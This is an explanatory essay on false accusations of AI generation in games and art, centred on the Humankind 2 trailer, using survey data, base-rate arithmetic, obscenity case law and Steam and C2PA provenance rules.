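Experiments with pictures have found clearer penalties. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reviews several in which an AI label made people like the same painting less and rate it as less beautiful, less profound and worth less. The effect depends on what people are asked to judge, though. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports that labels made content seem less accurate but had only limited effects beyond that.

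Most recent evidence on price comes from asking people what they would do. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9 per cent of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work than for AI-generated work. They were stating a general preference and did not have to spend any money.

Label experiments can both overstate and understate the effect of an accusation. Participants have little reason to doubt a label that researchers give them, whereas many viewers never see an accusation or don't believe it. If one viewer in ten believed it and marked the trailer down by 0.2 points, the average rating would fall by only 0.02. But a viewer who believes an accusation after the studio has denied it also believes that the studio is lying, and label experiments don't measure the effect of that belief. Participants are also paid to read to the end, while a player who suspects AI can close the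 video. Claude wrote both stories in Todasco and Cesare's experiment, so the experiment tested a false claim of human authorship, not of AI authorship.

People can also dislike a work before they suspect that AI made it. Chen and colleagues analysed an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether each of 50 pictures was human-made and named a favourite. Participants called their own favourite human-made 76.6 per cent of the time, while everyone else called the same pictures human-made 54.6 per cent of the time. In an experiment with poems, 230 people rated each poem before guessing who wrote it, and they were 11.5 percentage points more likely to guess a human for every extra point they gave on a seven-point scale. Because the rating came first, this suggests, but doesn't prove, that people infer authorship partly from enjoyment. Some of the people who called the trailer AI slop may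 already have disliked it, in which case the accusation did Amplitude little harm with them.

### What players say and what they buy

Survey estimates of how many players object to generative AI vary widely. Quantic Foundry, a company that studies why people play games, surveyed 1,799 players between October and December 2025. GamesMarket reported that 85 per cent had a negative attitude to generative AI in games and that 63 per cent chose the most negative answer. The respondents had volunteered for more questions after completing a profile of their gaming motives, so they were probably keener on games than most players.

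Boston Consulting Group (BCG, 2025) found almost the opposite when it surveyed about 3,000 gamers, including many baby boomers. According to its full report, using AI for art and animation met the most resistance of any use, yet only 10 per cent of adult gamers viewed it negatively. The two companies evidently reached very different people, and may have asked very different questions. The audience for a PC strategy game probably resembles Quantic Foundry's respondents more than BCG's.

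Disapproval of AI doesn't always stop people from buying a game. Bloomberg's *AI Mistakes Are Infuriating Gamers as Developers Seek Savings* (2026) described PC gamers as "obstinately hostile" to AI, but called *Arc Raiders*, whose developer was caught in the backlash, a surprise smash hit. *Crimson Desert* sold millions of copies despite AI-generated placeholder art. *AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development* (2026) cites an estimate that games disclosing AI on Steam have grossed a total of $660 million. These figures show that many players buy such games, but not how many more would have bought them if the developers had avoided AI.

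Ross Burton, a data analyst writing for the market research site Game Oracle, made the most direct attempt to answer that question. He compared 9,879 paid games released on Steam between January and October 2025, of which 17.9 per cent disclosed AI use. He used first-month reviews as a stand-in for sales, according to Game Oracle's *AI in Games*. PC Gamer's *Data analyst finds 'AI stigma' on Steam* reports that games with a disclosure had about 53 per cent fewer reviews than otherwise similar games without one, and that the gap was wider for more accomplished developers.

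Burton allowed for publisher, developer experience and type of game, but a small budget could still explain part of the gap. A developer who can't afford an artist is more likely both to use an image generator and to release a game that few people notice. Kano (2026) raised the same doubt about another statistical analysis in November. The Japanese headline, *Steamでは「AI使用開示作品」の売上が低い傾向あり。でもほんとに開示のせいなのか、“はなから負けパターン”が透ける分析*, asks whether disclosure is really to blame for the lower sales, or whether many of these games were set to fail from the start.

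Steam reviews show a similar pattern. *Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games* (Bazzaz and Cooper, 2026) collected 508,192 of them and found that reviewers recommended games that disclosed generative AI 68.4 per cent of the time, compared with 86.3 per cent for games tagged as procedurally generated. Open complaints about AI account for very little of this gap. Only 4.7 per cent of the reviews of AI-disclosing games mentioned AI, and without those reviews the recommendation rate would still be only about 69 per cent. The rest of the gap may reflect weaker games, or a dislike of AI that reviewers didn't express.

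Even if disclosure caused the entire 53 per cent, that figure would probably overstate the effect of a false accusation. A disclosure appears on the game's store page, where every careful shopper can read it. A wrongly accused game has no such notice, so many buyers will never hear of the accusation.

### The developers' complaint

On 28 June 2026, a Canadian independent developer posted on X about a game that a Steam reviewer had called "AI SLOP", although its makers said they had used no generative AI. The developer complained that anyone could make such accusations "with zero proof or repercussions". Creative Bloq reported that other developers on Reddit agreed, and that some called "AI slop" the "new standard insult". Some people suggested that Steam should audit accusatory reviews before publishing them.

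The complaint is plausible, but it doesn't establish that this accusation was false, and Creative Bloq declined to judge whether it was. It is also unclear how often false accusations happen. Wiesinger, Pirker and Helic (2026), in *Association between Player Perception and AI Disclosure on Steam*, found words associated with criticism of AI in 14 per cent of negative reviews of games without an AI disclosure, and in 24 per cent for games with one. But their word list included general insults such as "lazy", and the study covered only 19 games without a disclosure, some of which may have used AI without saying so.

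A small developer has the most to lose from a single review. According to Creative Bloq's account of Burton's figures, games without an AI disclosure averaged seven reviews in their first month. An angry accusation would be one of the seven reviews a shopper saw for such a game, while a studio with thousands of reviews would barely notice it.

*Crime Scene Cleaner*, by the Warsaw company President Studio, had sold over a million copies on Steam. In spring 2026, after a large free update, several reviewers accused the studio of using AI to generate some of its art. According to Plagiarism Today's *Game Developer Falsely Accused of Using AI* (2026), the studio replied that it did not use AI, but that it bought some ready-made art from online stores and could not be certain how that art was made. It also said that one of its own artists had created a prominent logo that might have an "AI feel".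 The studio replaced some of the disputed art, and the anger seems to have died down.

Some of the purchased art may have been AI-generated, so "falsely accused" is too strong a description of the whole case. The accusation about the logo is a better example of a mistake, if the studio's account is right. Either way, the studio had to write a public statement, offer to investigate players' suspicions one by one, and make new art for a game that people had already bought.

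The makers of *Shrine's Legacy* also denied a reviewer's claim that they had used AI. Users then found an old April Fool's Day post in which the studio had played with an AI tool, and treated it as proof, so the developers had to defend the post as well. Outlook Respawn reported that one reviewer admitted buying the game solely to look for signs of AI.

### Artists who have to prove their work

A freelance artist can't spread the harm from an accusation over many people and products, as a company can. In December 2022, moderators of Reddit's large r/Art forum banned the Vietnam-based illustrator Ben Moran for posting what they took to be an AI-generated picture. Moran had painted it and offered to show them the working file. A moderator replied that it didn't matter whether Moran had painted the picture, because it looked so much like AI, and advised Moran to find another style.

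Some Chinese buyers and sellers of commissioned character art have turned such disputes into a public contest called an "AI duidu", or drawing bet. For *But Can You Draw It Live?*, Shen, Carrera and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people who had taken part in one. The accuser challenges the artist to draw a new picture on a livestream. Often both sides leave money with an intermediary, commonly two or three times the price of a commission. Experienced artists and buyers then vote on whether the original picture involved AI, and the winner takes the money.

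The process is hard on the artist even before the vote. One accused artist drew for four hours after a full day's work while viewers mocked the early stages. In another case, the rules limited bathroom breaks to five minutes. An 18-year-old faced online abuse after their bet was cancelled and reported it to the police, who opened a case for insult. Artists who lose may also lose commissions, their certification on sales platforms, and their reputation with buyers.

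Shen and colleagues can't say how many of these artists were innocent, and none of the three accused artists they interviewed had won. Accusers won most bets, and one participant guessed that only "maybe ten or twenty" artists had ever cleared their names. Accusers may usually choose their targets well, as another participant believed, but artists can also lose because they are nervous, slow or unfamiliar with the rules. One artist thought finishing a picture by hand would be enough to win, and learned otherwise only after losing. The stakes are supposed to compensate artists who win, but the community has few ways to repair their reputations.

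Some artists seem to have changed how they work to avoid false accusations of using AI. An artist interviewed for *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026) had heard from friends who draw fan art that they now use a much more distinctive style or record time-lapse videos of themselves drawing. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) says new artists run a higher risk of accusation because they have not yet developed a recognisable style.

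But once artists have such a style, they may be afraid to leave it. Several accusers whom Shen and colleagues interviewed treated a difference from an artist's earlier work as a sign of AI, so experimenting can be risky. One of them also said that artists on a livestream sometimes avoided correcting their lines in case the corrections looked suspicious. This evidence comes from a few interviews, and some of it is second-hand. Nobody seems to have compared artists' work before and after an accusation, so it isn't known how common such changes are.

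By contrast, few viewers knew the names of the actors and crew of the Humankind 2 trailer, and no report describes them being harassed or losing work. But they did lose credit for the trailer. If viewers think about effort as Todasco and Cesare's readers did, those who believed the accusation thought the trailer took a few minutes of typing, when it actually took three days of filming.

### What audiences lose

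A viewer who wrongly dismisses a film as AI may miss something they would have enjoyed. That loss is real but hard to measure. Believing that AI made something also doesn't always spoil it. In the picture test that Chen and colleagues analysed, nearly a quarter of the people who judged whether their favourite picture was AI-generated thought it was.

Constant suspicion may do more damage than any single false accusation. Aftermath argued that always being on high alert makes people distrustful, dismissive and less open to other people's creative work. Two studies give this opinion some support. Bazzaz and Cooper read 600 reviews that discussed AI and found that some players who noticed several AI-generated elements in a game began to doubt the parts that people had probably made. In an experiment by Wolf and colleagues, people who had watched AI videos became more doubtful of real ones. Neither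 study followed people long enough to show whether the distrust lasts.

### Has Humankind 2 suffered?

No one has shown that the accusation did lasting harm to Humankind 2. The game isn't out yet, so it has no sales to lose. Steam doesn't publish wishlist counts, and even if it did, there would be no earlier period to compare with, because the trailer also announced the game. The controversy may even have brought the game extra attention.

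The documented harm to Amplitude is small. The studio had to answer accusations on the night of its announcement, send photographs to the press and release a making-of film. Someone had evidently filmed behind the scenes during the shoot, so the extra expense was probably mostly editing and staff time, though the studio has published no figure. For a while, much of the coverage was also about how the trailer was made instead of what players would do in the game.

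## Is "you know it when you see it" a dangerous standard?

"You know it when you see it" is a fair standard for calling a trailer bad but a poor one for claiming that AI made it, because filmed trailers can also look wrong. Unless AI-generated trailers are already common, most people who make that claim on feeling alone will be mistaken. Suspicion is still useful, because some studios have kept quiet about using AI until players found out.

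### Hawking's argument

Tom Hawking, who wrote Gizmodo's article, called "you know it when you see it" a "pretty dangerous standard". He didn't set out his reasoning formally, but it amounts to four premises:

1. AI-generated video often feels wrong in a way viewers can't name.
2. Buyers have good reason to suspect that anything a company shows them is AI-generated, and they avoid it if they think so.
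3. Video that people made without AI can feel wrong too.
4. Most people now put that feeling down to AI.

He concludes that many people who used no generative AI will be accused of using it anyway. He calls them "collateral damage" and says this already happens to writers because readers treat a fondness for dashes as a sign of AI.

The argument doesn't depend on whether the Humankind 2 trailer used generative AI. Hawking allowed that it might contain some, and if it does, another odd-looking filmed video would serve as well as an example.

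The fourth premise is exaggerated. Hawking wrote that "pretty much everyone" links an uncanny look with AI, and nobody has measured that. But his argument holds if enough people make that link to start a backlash. The first premise is out of date for the best models, whose video often doesn't feel wrong at all. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review of experiments with several kinds of media, concluded that on average people don't distinguish AI content from human content reliably better than chance. The video experiments described earlier were slightly more encouraging. Either way, this strengthens Hawking's case, because people who rely on the feeling miss a lot of AI video and also mistake filmed video for AI, which makes it an even worse guide than he suggested.

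Hawking concluded only that some innocent people will be accused, which is true of any imperfect standard. Whether this one is dangerous depends on how often it misleads people, how much harm the mistakes do and whether viewers have a better alternative. Hawking gave no figures. He also wrote that "we're right to be on the lookout for it", which is consistent with his argument because viewers can watch for AI without treating a feeling as proof.

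### Where the phrase comes from

The phrase became famous through an American obscenity case. Nico Jacobellis managed a cinema in Cleveland Heights, Ohio, and had shown *Les Amants* (*The Lovers*), Louis Malle's French film about a bored wife who leaves her family for a young archaeologist. Ohio's courts convicted him of possessing and exhibiting an obscene film and fined him a total of $2,500. The state's objections were almost entirely to one love scene in the last reel.

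In *Jacobellis v. Ohio* (1964), six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices voted to overturn a cinema manager's obscenity conviction, but they couldn't agree on a reason. Justice Potter Stewart thought that states could punish only "hard-core pornography". He declined to define it and doubted that he could ever do so intelligibly. "But I know it when I see it," he wrote, and this film was "not that". Stewart used the line to clear the manager, though people often quote it to justify condemning things on sight. According to Middle Tennessee State University's reference article *Jacobellis v. Ohio*, he later regretted that it might become his epitaph.

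Nine years later, the Court tried to replace intuition with a test. The defendant in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Miller v. California* (1973) had mailed out brochures for illustrated sex books, and five of them reached a restaurant whose manager and his mother opened the envelope and complained to the police. By then the justices had reversed convictions in 31 cases simply because at least five of them, each applying a separate test, thought the First Amendment protected the material. The majority in *Miller* complained that this practice had left them "subjectively judging each piece of material". Under their new test, a work is obscene only if it meets three conditions:

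- The average person, applying the standards of the community, would find that the work as a whole appeals to a "prurient" (unhealthy or shameful) interest in sex.
- It shows sexual conduct, which state law must define specifically, in a patently offensive way.
- As a whole, it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

Justice William Brennan, who had written the lead opinion in *Jacobellis*, thought this was still too vague. In his dissent in *Paris Adult Theatre I v. Slaton*, decided the same day, he wrote that the justices assumed they knew obscenity when they saw it but were "manifestly unable to describe it in advance". Booksellers therefore had no fair warning of what might get them prosecuted. Stewart joined the dissent.

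Hawking similarly complains that a studio can "do everything right" and still release something that looks weird. Nobody could have warned Amplitude that a newborn's view through a wide lens would strike so many people as AI. The penalty is much milder, and players who post a hasty comment don't owe a studio the safeguards that a court owes a defendant, but thousands of hasty comments can still do damage.

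### Judging the film and judging how it was made

Obscenity, unlike AI use, does not depend on how a film was made. The *Miller* test concerns what a film shows and how an audience would respond to it, so judges can apply it by watching. Several justices watched *Les Amants* before they voted. The U.S. Supreme Court's examples of what a state could ban included offensive depictions of sexual acts "actual or simulated", so it made no difference whether the acts on screen were real.

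Brennan noted that a court might also consider how a seller had advertised the material, or whether children could get it. But those factors concern how a work reaches its audience, and they too have nothing to do with how somebody made it.

Whether a clip is AI-generated depends on how it was made, not on how it looks. Suppose a camera recorded one clip and a model generated another that is identical down to the last pixel. Even an expert couldn't tell from the picture which one was AI-generated. Obscenity is different, because if one clip is obscene, so is the other, at least when the same people see them in the same circumstances. Real clips are hardly ever identical, so appearance does offer clues to how a clip was made, even though the viewer didn't see it being made.

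Agreement among viewers also counts for less in deciding whether a scene is AI-generated than in deciding whether it is obscene. Community standards are the measure of what is patently offensive, so the average person's judgment that a scene is offensive largely makes it so. An actor in Sofia played the Viking mother in the Humankind 2 trailer, and that would remain true even if every viewer thought a model had generated her.

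The standard therefore suits "slop" as a judgement of quality. People who find a trailer ugly or empty don't need to define "slop" first, any more than Stewart needed to define pornography. Others may disagree, but the studio's production files couldn't prove them wrong.

*Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of online hostility towards AI, describes "AI slop" as low-quality AI-generated content. People who use the term that way can easily feel as sure that AI made something as they do that it is bad.

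People can also wrongly infer a work's quality from how it was made. When Kotaku wrote about "GenAI slop" possibly appearing in a remake of *Tomb Raider*, the commentary *‘Tomb Raider’ Remake Developed Using Some AI* objected that the writer knew almost nothing about what the developers had used AI for. Someone who objects to any use of AI can reasonably reject the game for that reason, but can't yet know whether it looks bad.

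Some people have stopped relying on appearance. Shen and colleagues concluded that the Chinese drawing bets shifted the test from the artwork to the artist, who has to draw in front of an audience. The bets are unfair in other ways, but they do examine how someone works.

### What the feeling may be detecting

Research suggests that people who suspect AI wrote a text are often reacting to something that seems out of place. *Contextuality and Contradictions* (Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a survey of 74 school and university students in Vermont and on 11,882 tags that English Wikipedia editors had placed on pages they believed contained AI-generated text. More than 90 per cent of the students said they could at least sometimes tell when AI had written something. But some took mistakes as a sign of AI while others looked for a lack of mistakes, and some mentioned flowery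 language while others mentioned plain language.

The two groups also disagreed about what made a text seem AI-generated. Students were often suspicious of neutral, unemotional writing, while Wikipedia editors were suspicious of enthusiasm and promotional language. Morgenstern and colleagues attribute the difference to the setting. People seem to have flagged whatever tone was out of place, since a neutral tone is odd in a chat between friends but normal in an encyclopedia, and the reverse is true of a gushing one.

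The researchers didn't check which texts were really AI-generated, so the contradictions don't show that the students or editors were usually wrong. Models can write in many styles, and a text that doesn't suit its setting may well come from one. But if viewers judge video in a similar way, the people who found the Humankind 2 trailer strange were right that it didn't look like an ordinary game trailer, but wrong about why. This would also explain the earlier disagreement over whether the trailer was suspiciously sharp or suspiciously blurry, since both can seem out of place.

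The survey included a short conversation in which one person says to another, "this feels very chatgpt". Some students read the remark as a put-down rather than a claim about who wrote the text. Some people who called the trailer "AI slop" may likewise have meant little more than that they disliked it.

### How often would an "AI" verdict be right?

The answer depends on the viewer's hit rate, the viewer's false alarm rate and the base rate, which here is the share of all trailers that really are AI-generated. Bayes' rule, a standard result in probability, combines the three:

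share of "AI" verdicts that are right = (hit rate × base rate) ÷ [hit rate × base rate + false alarm rate × (1 − base rate)]

The numerator is the share of all trailers that are AI-generated and that the viewer recognises as such. The denominator is that share plus the share of human-made trailers that the viewer wrongly calls AI-generated, also counted out of all trailers.

A hypothetical viewer with a hit rate of 70 per cent and a false alarm rate of 40 per cent watches 1,000 trailers. If 200 of them are AI-generated, the viewer catches 140 but also wrongly accuses 320 of the 800 human-made trailers. Only 140 of the 460 accusations, or 30 per cent, are right. The table shows how the result changes with the base rate.

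| Base rate | AI trailers caught | Human-made trailers accused | "AI" verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 35 of 50 | 380 of 950 | 8% |
| 20% | 140 of 200 | 320 of 800 | 30% |
| 50% | 350 of 500 | 200 of 500 | 64% |

This viewer's accusations are more likely to be right than wrong only if more than about 36 per cent of trailers are AI-generated. If only 20 per cent are, an accusation still raises the chance that a trailer is AI-generated from 20 to 30 per cent, which is a reason to look more closely.

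The figures of 70 and 40 per cent are invented, but the rates from the five video experiments lead to much the same conclusion. At a base rate of 20 per cent, between 25 and 35 per cent of the "AI" verdicts from viewers in those experiments would be right. For nine in ten accusations to be right at that base rate, a viewer who correctly identifies 70 per cent of AI trailers could mistake only about 2 per cent of human-made trailers for AI.

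Nobody has counted how many game trailers are AI-generated. The nearest figures come from the June 2026 Steam Next Fest, an event where developers offer free demos. According to Engadget's *Around a fifth of Steam Next Fest demos*, 1,704 of the 8,700 games listed as taking part had a generative AI disclosure. Naavik's *Steam Next Fest's AI Problems*, an analysis in a games business newsletter, argued that this figure referred to submissions, and that only 550 of the 4,382 demos actually featured, or about one in eight, had a disclosure. If one in eight trailers were AI-generated, the hypothetical viewer's accusations would be right 20 per cent of the time.

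Both figures are only a rough guide. They count games rather than trailers, and they rely on developers to report their own use, so Naavik thought the true share was probably higher. AI use is probably less common in filmed trailers from large advertising agencies than in small developers' demos. If so, viewers had even less reason to trust a feeling about the Humankind 2 trailer.

If AI trailers become more common, this viewer's suspicions will be correct more often, even if the viewer gets no better at telling the difference. But that won't help studios that don't use AI, because the viewer will still accuse 40 per cent of human-made trailers.

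### Why a thousand viewers are not a thousand witnesses

A thousand people calling a trailer AI-generated would be much stronger evidence than one person doing so if they had all made their mistakes independently. Of 1,000 independent viewers with the rates above, about 700 would call a generated trailer AI, and about 400 would say the same of a human-made one. Chance would rarely move either number by more than 50, so the count would show which kind of trailer they had watched.

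But people who watch the same trailer see the same stretched faces and the same blur. Suppose 40 per cent of human-made trailers and 70 per cent of AI-generated trailers look odd to everybody, and the rest look odd to nobody. Each viewer still has a false alarm rate of 40 per cent and a hit rate of 70 per cent. But now all 1,000 viewers agree about every trailer, so their unanimous verdict of "AI" is no more reliable than one person's. If 20 per cent of trailers are AI-generated, that verdict is still right only 30 per cent of the time.

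Real audiences are somewhere between these extremes. Statisticians measure how far people's verdicts go together with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if the verdicts are independent and 1 if everybody always agrees. In a simple model where every pair of viewers has the same correlation, n verdicts carry about as much information as this number of independent ones:

n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

If the correlation between viewers' errors is 0.2, the judgments of 1,000 viewers provide about as much information as those of five independent viewers. If it is 0.05, they provide only as much as those of about 20. Nobody has measured the correlation for game trailers, but it can't be close to zero when the same distortion affects what everyone sees.

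Viewers also influence each other. Wikipedia's tags record this unusually clearly because editors can state a reason for each one. Until June 2026, fewer than a quarter of the reasons in any month cited the AI noticeboard, a page where editors coordinate the removal of AI-generated text. From July, between 53 and 70 per cent did. Most of these reasons consisted only of a link to the noticeboard. Morgenstern and colleagues point out that such a reason usually describes nothing in the text and relies on other editors having already noticed the page. Three editors had placed about 70 per cent of all the tags, so the number of tags is a poor guide to how many people made up their own minds.

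Relying on others can be reasonable, since an editor who follows a link to a careful discussion may know more than one who trusts a first impression. But when ten people rely on the same discussion or repeat the same post on X, they add no new evidence.

One person who points to an error others can check, such as a nonexistent Chinese character on a sign, therefore contributes more than a thousand people who agree that the trailer looks odd.

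### The case for suspicion

Players still have reason not to simply believe studios. Parrish noted that several developers disclosed their AI use on Steam only after getting caught. Some developers say they will replace AI images before players see them, but such images keep reaching players and leading to apologies, as Kotaku observed in an article about browsing Next Fest with an extension that blocks AI games.

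Studios also hold almost all the evidence, since players can't inspect the project files or interview the artists. If people had to wait for proof before voicing a suspicion, a studio could avoid awkward questions by keeping its files private.

Disclosing AI use can also expose a studio to protest that it would have avoided by keeping quiet. House House disclosed that it had used a large language model on its game *Big Walk*. Kicevski (2026) reported in *Big Walk's LLM Disclosure Could Cost It Votes at the IGF Awards* that 19 jurors of the Independent Games Festival then said they would abstain from voting.

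Buyers also cannot rely on shops to disclose AI use. Tim Sweeney, the head of Epic Games, whose online shop competes with Steam, opposes such disclosures. *Epic's Tim Sweeney Doesn't Think Gamers Have a Right to Know* (McFerran, 2026) quotes him calling them "just as partisan as mandatory political essays". Disclosures may also be incomplete. Insider Gaming reported that the Steam page for *Legacy Code: Relic Restorer* mentioned only AI-generated voices, although its reporter was certain that AI had also made the trailer, the cover image and the text on the page. However, the reporter judged this by eye, so the example relies on the standard in dispute.

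Developers don't always benefit from staying silent about their use of AI. Naavik found that the anger at Next Fest was concentrated on developers who had concealed it, and that six of the 25 games that gained the most wishlist entries had disclosed it. That is about twice the share among all the featured demos, though with only 25 games the difference could be chance. The comparison of Steam reviews described earlier suggested that disclosure goes with much lower sales. Popular games may be able to sell well despite a disclosure that would ruin an obscure game's sales. In any case, concealment is risky only because players look for AI, and that is probably the best argument for suspicion.

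This argument supports asking questions more than announcing verdicts. If every "AI" verdict became a public accusation, then at the hypothetical viewer's rates, secretly using AI would raise a studio's risk of being accused from 40 to 70 per cent, a difference of 30 percentage points. If viewers then became more suspicious but no more perceptive, the rates might rise to 50 and 78 per cent, a difference of 28 points. Viewers would expose more hidden AI use, but studios would have slightly less reason to avoid it, because half of those that used none would be accused anyway. To discourage hidden AI use, players need to get better at telling AI work from human work, or find a way to clear studios that were wrongly accused.

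Mistakes also affect some people more than others. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* describes "armchair detectives" hunting for AI-generated text in the literary world, and reports that accusations have disproportionately affected Black and other nonwhite authors. An established studio with a film crew can defend itself much more easily than a new author.

### Do false accusations help real slop?

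Zwiezen gave a different reason for restraint in Kotaku on 4 September. He argued that calling everything that looks "a bit off or fuzzy or bad" AI slop makes it easier for real slop to get through. He offered no evidence, but it is plausible. Players who have seen several accusations turn out to be wrong might ignore the next one, and a company that did use AI could cite Humankind 2 as proof that players make false accusations.

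The arithmetic supports part of this. At a base rate of 20 per cent, viewers with a hit rate of 50 per cent and a false alarm rate of 22 per cent would be right in 36 per cent of their accusations. More suspicious viewers, with rates of 78 and 50 per cent, would be right in only 28 per cent. Accusations therefore deserve less weight when people make them more freely.

There is little sign so far that people do. Amplitude's making-of film didn't end the criticism of System 3, publisher of *The James Pond Legacy*, whose chief was still responding to it on 16 September. On Wikipedia, the number of editors who placed AI tags rose from 128 in June to 163 in September. In the experiment described earlier, people who had watched AI-generated videos became more doubtful of later videos, which suggests the greater danger is distrust of everything.

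None of this tests Zwiezen's claim directly. System 3's critics had better evidence than Amplitude's critics did, and the Wikipedia editors may usually have been right. To test the claim properly, researchers would show some people an accusation that turned out to be false, then see whether they took a well-supported one less seriously than people who hadn't seen the false one. Nobody seems to have done this. Zwiezen's other reason, that false accusations hurt people who have worked hard, doesn't depend on the result.

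Kotaku had been far less cautious two weeks earlier. On 21 August, Parrish wrote that AI use is sometimes subtle but at other times "hits you over the head", and called the James Pond trailer an obvious case. System 3 had denied using generative AI, and the article treated the denial as absurd. Zwiezen wanted people to have "hard evidence or confirmation" before accusing anyone, but Parrish had no confirmation.

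Two writers on the same site needn't agree, and Parrish could point to specific errors in the James Pond trailer, while most critics of the Humankind 2 trailer had only its general look. But Parrish also relied on general look, writing that every 3D image in the James Pond trailer had AI's "telltale matte finish". Artists can give a cartoon character a matte surface without AI, so the finish was no better evidence than the sharpness or blur that others noticed in Humankind 2. Parrish's article could have taught readers to identify AI by its finish, and Amplitude showed its trailer four days later.

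## What evidence can show how a trailer was made?

The best evidence of how a trailer was made is the original camera files, which can show that a crew filmed it, and the artists' working files, which can show how they made the effects. Studios rarely publish either. Disclosures, watermarks and detection software can reveal that someone used generative AI, but they can't show that nobody did. The filming of the Humankind 2 trailer is no longer in serious doubt, so the files that matter most belong to the company that added the tornado and other effects.

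### Steam's AI disclosure

Valve, which runs Steam, requires every developer to fill in a questionnaire before it reviews a game. According to Valve's *Content Survey*, the third part covers two kinds of generative AI content. Pre-generated content is anything the developers made with the help of AI tools before release, such as art or sound. Live-generated content is what a model produces during play, and developers who use it must also describe how they stop the model from producing anything illegal.

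Valve rewrote Steam's AI disclosure form in January 2026. According to PC Gamer's *Steam updates AI disclosure form*, developers now have to declare pre-generated assets only if they use them in marketing or in content that "ships with your game, and is consumed by players". They don't have to declare tools that only save time behind the scenes, which presumably include coding assistants. But Valve's documentation still listed code among the things to declare after the change, so a developer who read both could reasonably be unsure whether to declare coding assistants.

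Steam's disclosure rule covers trailers. The form's main question, quoted in GosuGamers' *Steam revises AI policy while keeping generative content disclosure intact*, covers the game, "the store page, and any Steam community assets or marketing materials". GAMINGbible (2026) quotes a follow-up question that also mentions marketing. If an artist had put an AI-generated sky into the Humankind 2 trailer, Amplitude should therefore have declared it, at least after the trailer appeared on the game's Steam page. The wording is less clear about a trailer that a studio shows only at a fair, because "Steam" could modify "marketing materials" as well as "community assets". A studio probably wouldn't have to declare an AI sketch that an artist used only for planning, because no player would see it.

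Valve's staff compare the answers with the game and its store page before release. They check AI-generated content, like all other content, for illegal or infringing material and for consistency with the marketing. Valve's text doesn't require developers to hand over working files, so a reviewer looking for an undeclared AI image would have to judge by eye, as a player would. Players can report a game after release, and Valve's staff assess the reports. The text sets no specific penalty for a false answer about AI.

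In November 2026, Valve began requiring developers to run a game through Steam for at least five minutes before it will review the game, as Harper (2026) reported in *Valve Forces Steam Devs To Play Their Own Games*. Dent (2026), in *Valve just changed its Steam release rules*, explained that Valve wanted to clear a backlog caused by a surge in new games, many of them made with AI. The requirement may keep out a game that doesn't start, but it can't confirm what the developer said about the art.

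In a community count of 63,600 releases, 49.9 per cent of the games released in October 2026 had an AI disclosure, up from 1.7 per cent in January 2024, according to CriticalPixel's *Steam AI Disclosures Hit 49.9% of New Releases* (2026). Nobody knows what share of developers who use AI disclose it, so buyers cannot judge how strongly a missing notice suggests that a game was made without AI.

A missing AI notice lowers the chance that a game's trailer contains generated images, but not to anywhere near zero. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 trailers, or 20 per cent, contain them. If 70 per cent of their makers disclose this, 60 of the 860 games without a notice still have trailers with generated images, or 7 per cent. If only 30 per cent disclose it, 140 of 940 do, or 15 per cent. A missing notice is even weaker evidence once a studio has publicly denied using AI, because a studio willing to lie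 to its players would presumably lie to Valve too. This applies to the missing notice that GamesRadar+ pointed to on the Humankind 2 page.

Developers also have a motive to leave the notice out. Tim Sweeney of Epic Games, Steam's competitor, likened it to a "Scarlet Letter" and said it makes success "much, much, much harder" (Koselke, 2026, *Epic Games boss calls Steam AI disclosures "really irresponsible of Valve"*). Parrish cites 11 Bit Studios, which apologised for failing to disclose AI use in *The Alters*. An honest studio can also get the form wrong if a contractor doesn't mention which tools the artists used.

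Even a notice can be hard to interpret. Crystal Dynamics wrote on the Steam page of its *Tomb Raider* remake that people had "either replaced or refined" any AI-assisted assets. It then told Eurogamer that everything in the finished game would be "human-crafted". *‘Tomb Raider’ Remake Developed Using Some AI* pointed out that, if so, Valve's rule would not have required a notice. Perhaps the studio considers an AI picture human-crafted once an artist has painted over it, though many players would not.

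### Content Credentials

Content Credentials are a signed history that travels with a picture or video. The standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021. For a filmed shot, the system works as follows:

1. The camera records a clip and calculates its hash, a short code that changes completely if anybody alters even one pixel.
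2. The camera writes a small record, called a manifest, that contains the hash, the type of device and usually the time. It signs the manifest with a secret key stored inside the camera. A digital certificate connects that key to the manufacturer.
3. An editor opens the clip in software that supports the standard, changes it and exports a new version. The software writes a second manifest, which names the original clip as an "ingredient", lists the changes and contains a hash of the new version. The software signs this manifest with its own key.
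4. Every later program does the same, so the finished film carries a chain of manifests that leads back to the camera.
5. A viewer opens the film in a checking tool. The tool calculates the hash again, tests the signatures and looks up the certificates in a list of trusted issuers. If everything matches, it displays the history.

The standard has separate labels for camera footage, images made by a trained model, and mixtures of the two. With a complete chain of credentials, a viewer could have clicked on the shot of the running woman and seen which parts a camera had recorded and whether a generator had made the street behind her. No report mentions credentials for the Humankind 2 trailer. They would have been unusual, since camera makers have aimed the technology mostly at news photographers. Sony released the PXW-Z300, a camcorder that signs its video, only in 2025.

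A valid signature proves who signed a record and that nobody has changed the file since, but not that the record is complete. An artist can save an AI-generated sky as a picture without credentials and import it into a compositing program, which will at most record that somebody added a file of unknown origin. This could easily happen without any intent to deceive when a film passes through many programs.

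A camera's signature can also mislead. If a signing camera films a generated video on a very good screen, the footage will still carry a valid signature. In 2025, a photographer used the multiple-exposure mode of Nikon's Z6III to make the camera sign a picture it had not taken. Nikon suspended its authentication service and revoked the certificates.

A more common problem arises when a studio uploads a trailer to an online platform. The platform compresses it into new files, so the original hash no longer matches, and many platforms also discard the manifests. The viewer's tool then finds no credentials, as it would for a generated video that never had any or for nearly every film made before the standard existed. Losing its credentials doesn't make a video more suspicious, but its maker loses the benefit of that evidence.

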